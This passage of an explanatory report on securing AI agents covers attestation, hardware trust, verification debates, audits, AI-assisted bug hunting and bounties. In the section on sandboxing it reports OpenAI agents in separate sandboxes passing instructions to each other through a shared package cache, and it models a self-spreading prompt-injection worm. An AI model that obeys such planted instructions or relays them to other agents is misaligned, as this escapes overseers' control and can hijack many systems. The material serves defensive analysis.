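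1. The processor's firmware computes a hash M of the supervisor machine's initial state, including its kernel and start-up options. Software that loads later can go into further measurements, each of which the firmware updates as M := H(M, new component), so that both content and order count.
2. The company sends a random number as a challenge.
3. The firmware puts the number and the measurements into a report. A key in the hardware vouches for the report, and a certificate from the chip maker vouches for the key.
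4. The company checks the certificate and the signatures. It also checks that the random number is the one it sent, since otherwise someone could replay an old report.
5. It compares the measurements with those it expects from the reproducible build and the public log, and checks that the supervisor belongs to the right agent machine.
6. If everything matches, the company sends the access token over an encrypted connection that ends inside the measured machine. If anything differs, it sends nothing.

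This connects the source code to the server, which the cloud provider's word cannot do. But Abdollahi and colleagues caution that attestation does not prove that software remains uncompromised after it is measured. The supervisor machine contains a complete kernel, the policy engines and the code that parses the agent's requests, and an attack on any of them after step 6 would not change the report. As a partial safeguard, Airlock also anchors its log in an outside ledger, which makes later changes to old records detectable. In tests on a development board, the design reduced file performance and increased delay for short messages by less than 15 percent, but it cut network throughput by half or more.

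### Trust in the chip maker

Confidential virtual machines replace the cloud provider's host software in the trusted computing base with the chip maker's hardware, firmware and key management. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, an agent runtime that depends on two chip makers, AMD for the processor and NVIDIA for the graphics chips that run the model.

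Chip makers also make mistakes. In February 2025, Google researchers disclosed that anyone with administrator rights on the host could load altered microcode, the internal code that implements instructions, on several generations of AMD processors. This undermined the protection of confidential virtual machines, which are meant to shut out the host's administrator. AMD released a fix, and its attestation reports let a customer check that a server has it.

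Physical attacks are harder to fix. In October 2025, the academic paper *TEE.fail* showed that a device costing less than $1,000, placed between processor and memory, could extract Intel's attestation keys from a fully updated machine. With such a key, an attacker can sign a report that a machine is running software it is not running. Intel, AMD, Abdollahi and colleagues, and Bodea and colleagues all exclude such attacks from their guarantees. That is reasonable when the attacker cannot enter the building, but the cloud provider owns the building, so a customer who uses attestation still has to trust the provider not to open the server.

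Omega also measures the model, any additions to it and the tools that an agent uses. A new confidential virtual machine took about 18 seconds to start in Bodea and colleagues' tests, so Omega runs many agents inside one and measures the unchanging parts only once. Omega then assumes that a component behaves "according to its attested measurement". This is a small assumption for a calculator but a larger one for a language model, because the measurement identifies which model is running, not what it will do.

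### Harm through permitted channels

Even if all the assumptions above are true, an agent could still do damage. A correct monitor allows every action its policy permits, so an agent with permission to send email can send a dishonest email, and one with permission to merge code can merge flawed code. Abdollahi and colleagues therefore exclude misuse of authorised remote services from their guarantees.

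Part of this problem is loose policy. CoSAI, an industry coalition for secure AI, discusses an agent whose permissions limited which booking service it could call, but not whose reservation it could change. CoSAI recommends tying every permission to a particular user, action, resource and condition, and ensuring that authority only shrinks when one agent delegates to another. Cedar can express such rules.

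A proof also does not cover software outside the sandbox. SC Media's *AI agents need boundaries they can’t override* describes seven case studies of coding tools in which the boundary failed because trusted programs acted on what a restricted agent had produced. The boundary therefore has to include every program that trusts the agent's output, and there can be many.

The case for sandboxing is that training alone is not a reliable safeguard. *Guillotine* (2025), which proposes a special hypervisor for dangerous models, cites a result that if training does not completely remove an unwanted behaviour, some prompt can always bring it out. If so, limits on what a model can reach are needed however it was trained. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* divides the risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Anthropic says training has made failures less likely,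 but the possible damage grows as agents gain access.

Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, asks in his September essay whether sandboxing is enough, and says he is mostly refereeing other people's arguments. One argument he presents against relying on it is that sandboxed agents can still influence each other. At OpenAI, agents in separate sandboxes found they could leave instructions for each other in a shared package cache, and these instructions changed what the recipients did. Green notes that personal agents could pass instructions through email, Slack or shared documents in the same way. A message that takes over one agent and makes it forward the message to others would be a worm.

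Each sandbox could work perfectly while this happened. If a hijacked agent writes to k others, and a fraction q of them obey and forward the message, the number of newly hijacked agents grows in each round by the factor

R = k · q.

With 20 recipients (k) and a 10 percent success rate (q), R is 2, and the tenth round alone hijacks about 1,000 agents. The worm dies out if R is below 1. Rules that limit how many others an agent can contact reduce k, and models that resist planted instructions reduce q. Green adds that OpenAI has published evidence of self-replicating instructions of this kind, but nobody has seen them spread in the wild.

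### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend proof from the sandbox to the agent's conduct. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a system with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, which others can audit, that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model. The guarantee can be a probability:

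P(unacceptable effect, according to the world model) ≤ ε.

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, consider proof the only path to controlling AI more capable than people. They also propose hardware that runs a program only if it comes with a proof that it meets the required conditions.

The main objection predates the proposal. Fetzer (1988) argued in *Program Verification* that a proof can be certain only about an abstract program, and that claims about a physical machine always rest on evidence. Processors at least have manuals describing their behavior, but there is no equivalent for how a supplier will react to an agent's email. Yampolskiy (2017) adds that someone must also verify the verifier, which starts a regress. Fetzer's objection is more serious, because the small cores of proof assistants greatly shorten this regress.

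Proponents can answer that a world model only has to allow for everything people might do, not predict exactly what they will do. The SeKVM proof treats the untrusted Linux host this way and holds for every possible host. That is possible because page tables confine the host whatever it does, but nothing confines the supplier. If the model allows for every reaction to an email, the verifier would have to reject almost every email, because almost any of them could end in harm. If the model excludes unlikely reactions, the guarantee depends on someone having correctly judged which reactions are unlikely.

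A simple bound shows how much depends on this judgement. Let δ be the probability that the world model is wrong in a way that matters. Harm can occur only if the model is wrong, or if it is right and the agent still causes an effect that the proof permits with probability at most ε. So

P(harm) ≤ ε + δ.

With ε at one in a billion and δ at 1 percent, the bound is about 1 percent, and a better proof would not noticeably improve it. For a medical pump or a power grid with well-understood physics, engineers may be able to use measurements to make δ small. For a general-purpose agent that writes to people and runs code on the internet, nobody has shown how to estimate δ.

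## Reviewing open-source code through audits and AI-assisted search

Most of the code that confines an agent has no proof, so the case for relying on it rests on people and tools that search it for flaws. Open-source developers publish their code, which lets anybody join the search. How much an outsider can check depends on what else they publish:

| Published | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|
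| Source code | Whether the code contains flaws |
| Specification | Whether it requires what users actually want |
| Proofs | Whether the checker accepts them, and what they assume |
| Build instructions | Whether the installed program comes from that source code |
| Policy | Whether the rules leave a gap, such as a way for the inventory to leave the company |

Few people can do all of this. Someone who spots a memory error in C may overlook a theorem that permits too many disclosures. Publishing code also doesn't guarantee that anyone will review it. A public repository records who changed each file, but not who read it carefully and found nothing, so outsiders can't tell how much review the code has had.

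### Do many reviewers make bugs easy to find?

In *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1999), the programmer Eric Raymond wrote that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". He meant that in a large enough group of testers and developers, someone will soon notice each problem and someone else will see how to fix it. This works best for bugs that get in users' way. The missing ownership check in `give_unchecked` would bother nobody until an attacker exploited it, so having many satisfied users would not show that anyone had reviewed the code.

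Ozment and Schechter (2006) tested the idea in *Milk or Wine* on OpenBSD, an open-source operating system. OpenBSD is a favourable case because its developers have systematically audited their code since 1996. They traced 140 vulnerabilities reported over seven and a half years to the version in which each first appeared. Of these, 87 (62 percent) were already in the code when the study period began in 1998. It took more than two and a half years to find the first half of those 87.

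The old code did improve. Reports of old vulnerabilities fell from 0.051 a day to 0.024, or from one every 20 days to one every 42. A statistical model fitted to these reports estimated that people had found 67.6 percent of the old vulnerabilities by the end, which leaves about

87 / 0.676 − 87 ≈ 42

still in the code. The data do not include the hours people spent looking, however, and a drop in effort would look the same as a drop in flaws.

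*Secure Open Source Collaboration* (Meneely and Williams, 2009) studied the Linux kernel in a Red Hat product and found that files changed by nine or more developers were 16 times as likely to have a vulnerability as files changed by fewer. Attention from many people had not removed these flaws. The developers didn't necessarily cause them, though, because large, complicated files attract both developers and bugs.

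Flaws are harder for reviewers to find when someone hides them on purpose. In February 2024, a person using the name Jia Tan released a backdoored version of xz, a compression library for Linux. Jia Tan had contributed useful changes for more than two years and earned the right to publish releases. On some Linux systems the remote-login program loads xz indirectly, and the backdoor would have let its author run commands on those machines.

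Most of the malicious code in the XZ Utils backdoor was in the public repository, inside files that looked like test data. The script that activated it was only in the release archive, which few people compare with the repository. A reproducible build from that archive would have reproduced the backdoor too. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the backdoor about five weeks after the release because remote logins on a test machine took half a second too long. He published a warning before it reached the stable releases of the major Linux distributions. Public source code helped Freund trace the delay to its cause, but he might not have investigated if the backdoor had been efficient enough to avoid slowing logins.

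### Anderson's symmetry argument

Publishing code also helps attackers search it for flaws. Ross Anderson (not the Anderson of the 1972 report) argued in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) that under ideal conditions openness helps attackers and defenders equally.

His argument starts from a model of software reliability. Let r be the rate at which an hour of testing finds a particular flaw, and suppose that defenders repair each flaw as soon as they find it. After t hours of testing, the flaw is still there with probability e^(−rt). Some flaws are easy to find and others extremely hard. A simple way to represent this is to assume that every tenfold range of r contains the same number of flaws, so that K/r is the density of flaws at rate r. The expected rate at which another hour of testing finds a flaw is then

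∫ r · e^(−rt) · (K/r) dr = K/t.

The rate depends only on the original quality of the code, K, and on the testing so far. Doubling the total testing halves the rate. OpenBSD's old vulnerabilities dropped by about half in seven and a half years, which fits the model only if the code had already had nearly seven years' worth of similar testing. That is plausible for code of its age, but two figures are too few to confirm the model.

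Now suppose the developers keep the source code secret, which makes every flaw λ times harder for everyone to find. Each r becomes r/λ:

∫ (r/λ) · e^(−rt/λ) · (K/r) dr = K/t.

The λ cancels out, so with K = 5 and 1,000 hours of testing, an attacker finds a flaw about every 200 hours in either case. Secrecy makes each remaining flaw harder to find, but it leaves more of them because it also made the defenders' search less effective.

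Anderson's argument shifts the debate to which ideal condition fails in a given system and whom that failure favours. He did not claim that real systems meet these conditions.

One such condition is immediate repair. Suppose attackers find a certain flaw at rate a per day and defenders at rate d, and that a repair takes D days to reach users. The attackers succeed if they find the flaw first or during the repair:

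P = a/(a + d) + d/(a + d) · (1 − e^(−aD)).

If each side needs 1,000 days on average to find the flaw and repairs take 90 days, P is about 54 percent. A tool that makes both sides search ten times faster leaves the first term unchanged, since neither side gains on the other. But the attackers then have a good chance of finding the flaw within the 90 days, so P rises to about 80 percent. P returns to 54 percent only if repairs also become ten times faster.

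Timing can also favour one side. Defenders get a head start when a company gives them a new search tool before anyone else, while attackers learn where to look from news of a flaw. In October 2026, details of two critical flaws in the web programming language PHP leaked before the fixes were due to be released. Ondřej Surý, who maintains PHP packages for Linux, told The Indian Express' *Who keeps the internet running* that people then began searching for the flaws with AI, and the developers brought the release forward by a day.

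Defenders also have the harder task because they have to find nearly every flaw, while an attacker may need only one. If a program has 100,000 equally obscure flaws and the defenders have found 10,000, an attacker who finds one of the original flaws at random has a 90 percent chance of finding one the defenders missed. Large programs are therefore hard to defend by search alone, whether or not their code is public.

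### A commissioned audit

A developer or user who doesn't want to depend on volunteers can pay specialists to read the code. In 2024, the FreeBSD Foundation commissioned the French security company Synacktiv to audit two parts of the FreeBSD operating system, with funding from Alpha-Omega, a project that pays for open-source security work. One was bhyve, a hypervisor that does much the same job as KVM on Linux. The other was Capsicum, which restricts what a program can reach. An audit of this kind usually goes through seven steps:

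1. The client and the auditors agree on a scope, meaning the code, the version and the number of working days. If an auditor can read 1,000 lines a day, 60 person-days cover 60,000 lines. That may be enough for the exposed parts of a hypervisor, but it is 0.3 percent of a kernel with 20 million lines.
2. They agree on a threat model. For a hypervisor, the attacker typically controls the guest kernel and can send any request to the devices that the hypervisor imitates.
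3. The auditors read the code by hand. They follow each value that the attacker controls, such as the length of a message, to the places where the host uses it, and look for a missing check.
4. They fuzz the parts that handle complicated input, sending millions of generated requests to an imitated device while a tool watches for memory errors.
5. They write a report that gives each flaw's location, class and severity, a way to reproduce it, and a suggested repair.
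6. The developers repair the flaws in private and publish the fixes with an advisory.
7. The auditors retest the repaired version to confirm that each fix works and doesn't merely block the example in the report.

Synacktiv reported 27 vulnerabilities and weaknesses. One was an out-of-bounds write in bhyve's emulated USB controller, which could write beyond the memory set aside for its data. An attacker with full control of a virtual machine could use this error to run code in the bhyve process on the host. FreeBSD fixed it in September 2024 and fixed another missing boundary check in the same USB code later that month.

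Because bhyve runs inside a Capsicum sandbox, an attacker who took over the bhyve process would still have had limited access to the host. But the audit also led to a FreeBSD kernel fix for a flaw that might have let a program escape from Capsicum. Auditing the two components together made sense because a weakness in one makes a flaw in the other more serious.

A retest covers only the reported flaws. An audit applies to one version of the code, and later changes can add new flaws. A report with few findings is hard to interpret because the auditors may have had too little time or looked in the wrong places.

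Even specialists can produce long lists of issues that include few vulnerabilities. An engineer from the security company Trail of Bits, working in cooperation with OpenAI, spent a week on curl, a widely used program and library for transferring data. In the newsletter *Daniel's week, June 12, 2026*, curl's lead maintainer reports that this produced 22 issues, of which the project had by then confirmed one as a vulnerability (Stenberg, 2026).

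### How AI-assisted search works

A language model can read code as an auditor does, but it can repeat the reading thousands of times and pursue every suspicion. Most of those suspicions are wrong or minor, so a useful system needs a way to discard them. Microsoft's system MDASH uses more than 100 specialised agents for this. The Hacker News' *Microsoft's MDASH AI System Finds 16 Windows Flaws Fixed in Patch Tuesday* (2026) describes its stages, which would work like this on the page-table function with the missing ownership check:

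1. The system analyses the source code and builds a threat model. Here it would note that an attacker who controls the host can choose both the page and the virtual machine.
2. "Auditor" agents read the exposed code. One flags that `give_unchecked` never looks at the page's current owner.
3. "Debater" agents try to refute the finding, for example by looking for a check in every function that calls this one.
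4. The system groups findings that describe the same flaw in different words.
5. "Prover" agents try to demonstrate the flaw. A short test could give the same page to two machines and show that both tables contain it.

The last step is not a proof in the sense of the earlier sections, since it shows only that one bad run exists.

The debate stage can help a great deal even if the debaters make mistakes. Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidate flaws are real, and the debaters wrongly refute 10 percent of the real ones and rightly refute 90 percent of the false ones. Then 90 real flaws and 90 false alarms survive, so the share of real flaws rises from 10 to 50 percent. The gain is smaller if the auditor and the debater misunderstand the code in the same way, which may be why MDASH uses a different model for the counterarguments.

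MDASH found 16 of the vulnerabilities that Microsoft fixed in Windows in spring 2026. In a separate test on an unpublished driver with 21 planted flaws, it found all 21 with no false positives. But iTnews' *Microsoft's MDASH AI vulnerability scanner finds four critical Windows RCEs* reports that Microsoft published neither the false-positive rate for its real searches nor the number of candidate flaws from which the 16 came. Planted flaws may also be easier to recognise than accidental ones that programmers' colleagues missed.

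### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for general release. It also ran the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May the model had flagged 23,019 candidate flaws in these projects and estimated that 6,202 were of high or critical severity.

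The table shows the candidates' progress from discovery to repair. The November figures come from Anthropic's (2026) dashboard, and the two May figures for outside review come from SecurityWeek's *Anthropic*.

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
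| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

Anthropic calls the reported flaws "disclosed", meaning that it told the maintainers about them, not that it published the details (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*).

Some reports skip the outside review, so the table is not a strict sequence. Of the 5,087 flaws reported by November, 3,225 went directly to maintainers, some of whom had asked for unchecked findings. These reports may include false alarms. The outside firms reported the other 1,862 but had not reported thousands of confirmed findings. Anthropic says that it and its partners lack the capacity to report everything they confirm.

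Human reviewers had confirmed 94.2 percent of the findings they examined by November, but these were only 15.8 percent of all candidates:

6,009 / 6,376 ≈ 94.2 percent, and 6,009 / 37,966 ≈ 15.8 percent.

The 94.2 percent figure cannot be extrapolated to the other 31,590 candidates, because Anthropic prioritizes severe findings and the reviewed group is therefore not a random sample. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), "confirmed" also includes duplicates and real bugs that a maintainer is unlikely to fix, for instance because the code is not normally reachable.

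A small test on unreviewed reports gave a very different result. In autumn 2026 Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a service that scans a project at its maintainers' request and leaves them to check the findings. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that curl enrolled at the end of October and heard back within days. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), curl received 45 reports. Stenberg had assessed 34 of them, of which 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were low-severity vulnerabilities. One heavily reviewed project can't represent hundreds of others, but the result shows how much the 94.2 percent figure could depend on which findings the firms received.

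The model's severity ratings need the same caution. By May, reviewers had checked 1,752 of the findings that Claude rated high or critical and agreed with that rating for 62.4 percent. In a chart on the November dashboard, the firms put 1,373 of 1,430 such findings (96 percent) in the same range, but much of the improvement may come from selection. The chart covers only findings on Anthropic's disclosure ledger, a public list of what it has reported or plans to report. Anthropic reports severe findings first, so a finding that a firm had downgraded in May would be less likely to appear there.

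The number of candidates keeps growing faster than the number of reports. Between May and November, Anthropic added 14,947 candidates and 3,491 reports to its totals, more than four candidates for each report.

### The dispute over unpublished data

Bruce Schneier, a writer on computer security, objected in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that Anthropic was asking people to trust these claims without releasing the details outsiders need to check them. He called the data fishy and found it strange that so few of the flaws had been repaired. He also rejected the common belief that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities.

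Anthropic does not appear to have answered him directly, but two weeks earlier it had explained that it withholds details because publishing an unrepaired flaw would help attackers. It follows the usual practice of waiting 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch, before publishing. It attributed the low number of repairs partly to the early date, partly to maintainers fixing flaws without issuing an advisory, and partly to a shortage of people to write fixes.

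The ledger is a partial remedy. For each finding, Anthropic puts the project, location, description and severity ratings into a file and publishes a hash of that file. When the waiting period ends, it publishes the file. Anyone can then recompute the hash, and a match shows that Anthropic has not changed the finding since publishing the hash. The method can't show that a hidden finding is real or how the model compares with others. Settling the dispute over that comparison would require running several models on the same code with the same budget and having people check the results. Schneier's claim about Mythos also lacks such evidence.

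Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, has used the ledger to check Anthropic's totals. Garrity (2026), in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, complained in June that the ledger had not changed since its launch almost three weeks earlier, and that Anthropic published severity ratings without the measurements behind them. By November the ledger had 7,349 entries, and Infosecurity Magazine reports how he sorted them:

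| Status | Entries |
|---|---|
| Reported, not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Marked as fixed | 217 |
| Duplicate | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |

More than a quarter of the entries were duplicates or withdrawn. In September, VulnCheck (2026) had counted only two duplicates. Garrity doubts that the 94.2 percent figure properly accounts for them.

Anthropic's definitions explain some of this. Anthropic publicly lowered three of its totals between October and November because, it says, it had found many duplicates among its own reports, marked them and stopped counting them. A withdrawn entry is not always a false alarm, because any edit to a finding produces a new hash and a new entry. The dashboard counts 629 patches, while Garrity found 217 ledger entries marked as fixed. The ledger hides most details until the waiting period is over, so it may list a repaired flaw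 as merely reported for some time. Outsiders can't confirm that explanation until the entries are open, which was Schneier's complaint.

### The GitHub and Microsoft pilot

GitHub and its owner Microsoft tried a different approach in November 2026, with much more human checking for far fewer projects. In Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, GitHub describes how the pilot reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 private reports for six open-source projects. 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, gives the steps:

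1. A Microsoft security model scanned the code.
2. GitHub's security team removed duplicate findings.
3. Seven Microsoft researchers checked by hand that each remaining problem was real and worked out a repair. They spent about two days on each project.
4. The maintainers received a private report with the suggested repair.

Two of the six projects are software for agents. AutoGPT is a framework for building them, and FastMCP connects them to tools. The others include Netty, a networking library, and ImageMagick, an image-processing program. By 15 November, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws and shipped 14 of the fixes in a release.

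That is a much higher share than in two larger programmes. Trail of Bits publishes similar totals for its own AI-assisted work on 70 codebases.

| Programme | Reports | Known repairs | Share repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing, open source | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |
| Trail of Bits | 2,036 | 466 | 23% |
| GitHub and Microsoft | 99 | 55 | 56% |

The comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from human checking and suggested repairs. GitHub chose its six projects from those its security fund already supports, so their maintainers may have had more time. Many of the Glasswing reports were also recent. The pilot's selection could also leave real flaws in the code, because thousands of findings were discarded.

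### Flaws in the software that isolates agents

Anthropic's list of published findings includes several in software that can separate an agent from its host. One is in Firecracker, and another is in runc, which starts containers for Docker and many other systems. A third is in the WebAssembly Micro Runtime, which runs programs in WebAssembly, a portable code format with its own sandbox. The severities come from the dashboard. The last column gives the usual repair for each class of flaw, which may differ from the actual patch.

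| Component | Class of flaw | Severity | Usual repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel, code for waiting on locks | Use after free | High | Keep memory reserved until its last user has finished |
| Linux kernel, code for watching many files at once | Use after free | High | The same |
| Firecracker, imitated device | Out-of-bounds write | High | Fix the size at start-up and check every access against it |
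| runc | Following a link planted in a container image | Medium | Refuse links that lead outside the container |
| WebAssembly Micro Runtime | Out-of-bounds write | Critical | Check the length before writing |

Each has a public advisory that lists the corrected versions. In a use-after-free error, a program keeps using memory it has already released. Both kernel flaws could let an ordinary program gain full privileges, which would defeat the isolation of any container on the machine.

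The Firecracker flaw is the most instructive of these because it let a guest affect memory on the host, which a small virtual machine is supposed to prevent. The guest could trigger the error by changing a setting of the emulated device after the device had started. Firecracker's developers wrote it in Rust and had checked some of its functions with Kani. But code that handles a guest's memory directly has to bypass some of the Rust compiler's checks, and checking one function with Kani gives no assurance about another.

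The list has no flaws in KVM, gVisor or Wasmtime (another WebAssembly runtime). This is weak evidence in their favour, because Anthropic names a project only after the waiting period for a finding ends, so it could have reported flaws in any of them that are not yet public. It also does not publish how thoroughly it searched each project.

### How many flaws remain

A single search is a poor measure of how many vulnerabilities remain in a program, as curl showed in 2026. In May, heise online's *Mythos finds a security vulnerability in curl* reported that a scan with Mythos had found only one. By 12 June, curl's maintainers had 18 vulnerabilities waiting for the next release, and Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, announced 22 more fixes for October. Other people had kept finding flaws using other tools and methods.

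A long list of findings is just as hard to interpret. A search that finds 50 flaws might have found nearly all the flaws in a program with 55, but hardly any in a program with 5,000. Anthropic's totals also grow when it scans more projects or uses a better model, even if no code has changed.

The overlap between two searches tells us more. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If two independent searches find n₁ and n₂ flaws with m in common, the estimated total is

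N ≈ n₁ · n₂ / m.

Suppose one team finds 50 flaws and another finds 40. If both teams found 25 of the same flaws, the estimated total is 80. The teams have found 65 different flaws, so about 15 remain. If they found only 10 of the same flaws, the estimated total is 200. They have then found 80 different flaws, and about 120 remain.

This only works if the searches are independent and every flaw is about equally easy to find. In practice, searches tend to find the same easy flaws, which makes m too large and the estimate too low. Two runs of the same model are especially likely to miss the same flaws, so the duplicates within Anthropic's ledger are weak evidence of what Claude misses. Overlap with other people's work would be more useful. Garrity noticed several flaws in the ledger that had been patched before Anthropic reported them, and an OpenSSL flaw that the security company AISLE had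 reported and helped fix first. Nobody has published such matches systematically enough for an estimate.

The number of flaws found also doesn't measure danger. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) found confirmed attacks for only 14 of 1,061 vulnerabilities attributed to AI-assisted discovery (1.3 percent), roughly the same rate as for vulnerabilities in general. One reachable flaw in Firecracker can matter more to the security of an agent's sandbox than hundreds in an image library the agent never uses.

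## Bug bounties

A bug bounty is a standing offer of money to anyone who reports a flaw of a listed kind. The company offering it pays only for the flaws people report, whereas it pays auditors for a fixed number of working days even if they find nothing. A company that runs agents in virtual machines cares more about one escape to the host than about hundreds of minor bugs, and it can set its rewards to match.

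### From the price list to the fix

Google's kvmCTF covers KVM, the hypervisor inside Linux. When it opened in June 2024, Google (2024) published these prices for an attack from inside a virtual machine:

| What the attack achieves | Reward |
|---|---|
| Full escape from the virtual machine | $250,000 |
| Writing to memory at any address | $100,000 |
| Reading memory at any address | $50,000 |
| Writing to memory only at some distance from a known object | $50,000 |
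| Crashing the host | $20,000 |
| Reading memory only at some distance from a known object | $10,000 |

A programme also publishes its scope. According to Dark Reading's *Google opens 250K bug bounty contest for VM hypervisor*, kvmCTF pays only for previously unknown flaws in KVM. It excludes attacks that start from the host and flaws in QEMU, a program that imitates devices for virtual machines. The Firecracker flaw in the previous section would not have qualified, because it was in an imitated device rather than in KVM.

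Participants reserve a time slot, log in to a virtual machine on a Google server and attack the host. They prove the attack worked by capturing a flag, which is secret text they couldn't otherwise reach. For some of the smaller rewards, they can use a host that runs a memory-error detector and earn the flag by triggering the detector.

The programme then triages the report, which means deciding whether the flaw is real, new, in scope and serious. In most programmes people do all of this by hand, but in kvmCTF the flag already shows that the attack works. If two people report the same flaw, programmes usually pay only the first. The developers then write a fix, release it and publish an advisory. Google receives the details of a new KVM flaw only after the kernel's developers have released a patch, so it gets no head start over other users of KVM.

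A bug bounty pays for the report of a bug, but the developers still have to fix it. Bounties also don't provide systematic coverage. An audit report lists the code that the auditors examined, but bounty hunters choose where to look and rarely report that they read a file and found nothing.

### Many searchers with falling returns

The main advantage of a bounty is the number of people it can attract. If each of n independent searchers has a chance q of finding a certain flaw, the chance that at least one of them finds it is

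1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

With q at 2 percent, one searcher will probably miss the flaw, but 100 searchers find it with a probability of about 87 percent.

In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2017), Maillart, Zhao and colleagues studied 35 public programmes. They found that a researcher's chance of finding another bug in the same programme falls rapidly with each bug found, and that higher rewards can hardly make up for it. For example, if each further bug is half as likely as the last but pays 1.5 times as much, its expected value is 75 percent of the previous one's (0.5 × 1.5). At some point the researcher does better to move to a new programme where the easy bugs are still there. Maillart and colleagues conclude that a programme needs a large crowd with varied skills more than long service from a few people.

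AI tools weaken this advantage because the formula assumes that searchers work independently. Infosecurity Magazine reports that in May 2026 Linus Torvalds called the Linux kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable" because different researchers using the same tools were reporting the same flaws. A hundred people who run the same model may find little more than one of them would alone, and each duplicate still needs triage.

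### What an unclaimed reward shows

Stuart Schechter proposed in *How to Buy Better Testing* (2002) that a bounty could also measure security. A developer would offer a small reward and keep raising it until somebody sold a flaw. The highest reward at which nobody sells would indicate how strong the system is.

The argument depends on what searchers expect to earn. If a search costs c and has a chance q of producing the first report of a flaw, a reward B is worth pursuing only if

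q · B > c, or B > c/q.

A search that costs $30,000 and has a one-in-ten chance of finding a flaw is profitable on average only if the reward exceeds $300,000. If capable people know about a smaller reward and nobody claims it, finding a flaw probably costs more than the reward.

A researcher who finds a flaw may be able to sell it for more than the bounty. Microsoft has offered up to $250,000 for flaws in its hypervisor, Hyper-V. In 2019 Zerodium, a company that bought unknown flaws and sold them to governments, offered up to $500,000 for an escape from Hyper-V. Some researchers would refuse to sell to a company whose customers want to use the flaw and keep it unrepaired. Others might sell, so Microsoft's unclaimed reward is weak evidence of how hard an escape is to find.

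A lack of bug reports also doesn't prove that anyone looked. Few people can attack a hypervisor, and they may have judged other targets more profitable. A developer using Schechter's measure therefore also needs evidence of effort, such as how many people reserved a time slot and how long they worked.

Even when a reward is large, the fact that nobody has claimed it doesn't show that the software has no flaws. *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* reports a KVM flaw that had gone unnoticed in the Linux kernel for 16 years. The flaw was therefore there when kvmCTF opened, yet nobody claimed the program's top reward for well over a year. This is consistent with Schechter's measure, which estimates the cost of finding a flaw and doesn't claim that none exists. But the estimate goes out of date when the cost of searching falls, as it has with AI.

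### Bounties for kernels, hypervisors and sandboxes

Google's kernelCTF pays for working exploits against the Linux kernel, on which every container depends. Google's rules let participants use known flaws as well as new ones, because the aim is to learn which techniques work and whether experimental defences stop them. Google asks participants to publish their exploits so others can learn from them. Only the first submission counts for each long-term kernel version. In 2022, kernelCTF's predecessor offered $20,000 to $91,337 for a new exploit, and up to $133,337 with bonuses for defeating the experimental defences, according to Packet Storm's *Google wants to make Linux kernel flaws harder to exploit*.

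Apple runs a bug bounty for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for a phone. In *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* (2024), Apple offered up to $1 million for a remote attack that runs code with any privileges the attacker chooses, and up to $250,000 for one that reads users' requests from outside the protected boundary. It also offered up to $50,000 for accidental disclosure through a configuration mistake, a kind of failure that most proofs don't cover. Apple gave researchers a virtual version of the server software to run on a Mac and the source code of some components.

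| Programme | Top reward | Evidence that it pays or remains open |
|---|---|---|
| kvmCTF | $250,000 | A reported payment of that amount for a KVM escape in 2026 |
| kernelCTF | $133,337 (2022 terms) | Google's suspension of October 2026 does not cover it |
| Private Cloud Compute | $1,000,000 (2024 terms) | Apple extended its general bounty in October 2025 |

Apple said in October 2025 that it had paid more than $35 million to over 800 researchers since 2020, but that total covers all its products.

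No verified kernel appears to have a standing bounty. The drone event at DEF CON invited attacks on a system running seL4 but lasted only a few days. A bounty for seL4 would be most useful if it covered boot code, configurations without security proofs, and hardware assumptions, since the flaws developers have found were in those areas. A reward for a flaw in the verified C code would also test the proof's assumptions, though it might stay unclaimed for years.

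Agent sandboxes also appear to have no dedicated bounty. gVisor comes closest, because Google's open-source programme covered the latest versions of all software in Google-owned repositories, including gVisor. Google has now suspended that part of the programme, although it may still accept some gVisor reports through its cloud programme.

### The cost of a valid report

Language models have made reports cheap to write, but somebody still has to assess them. If triage takes t hours per report on average and a share p of the reports is valid, there are 1/p reports for each valid one, so each valid report costs

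t/p hours.

If each report takes two hours to review, finding a valid one takes about 13 hours on average when 15 percent of reports are valid and 40 hours when 5 percent are. The drop from 15 to 5 percent triples the time per valid report, however long each review takes.

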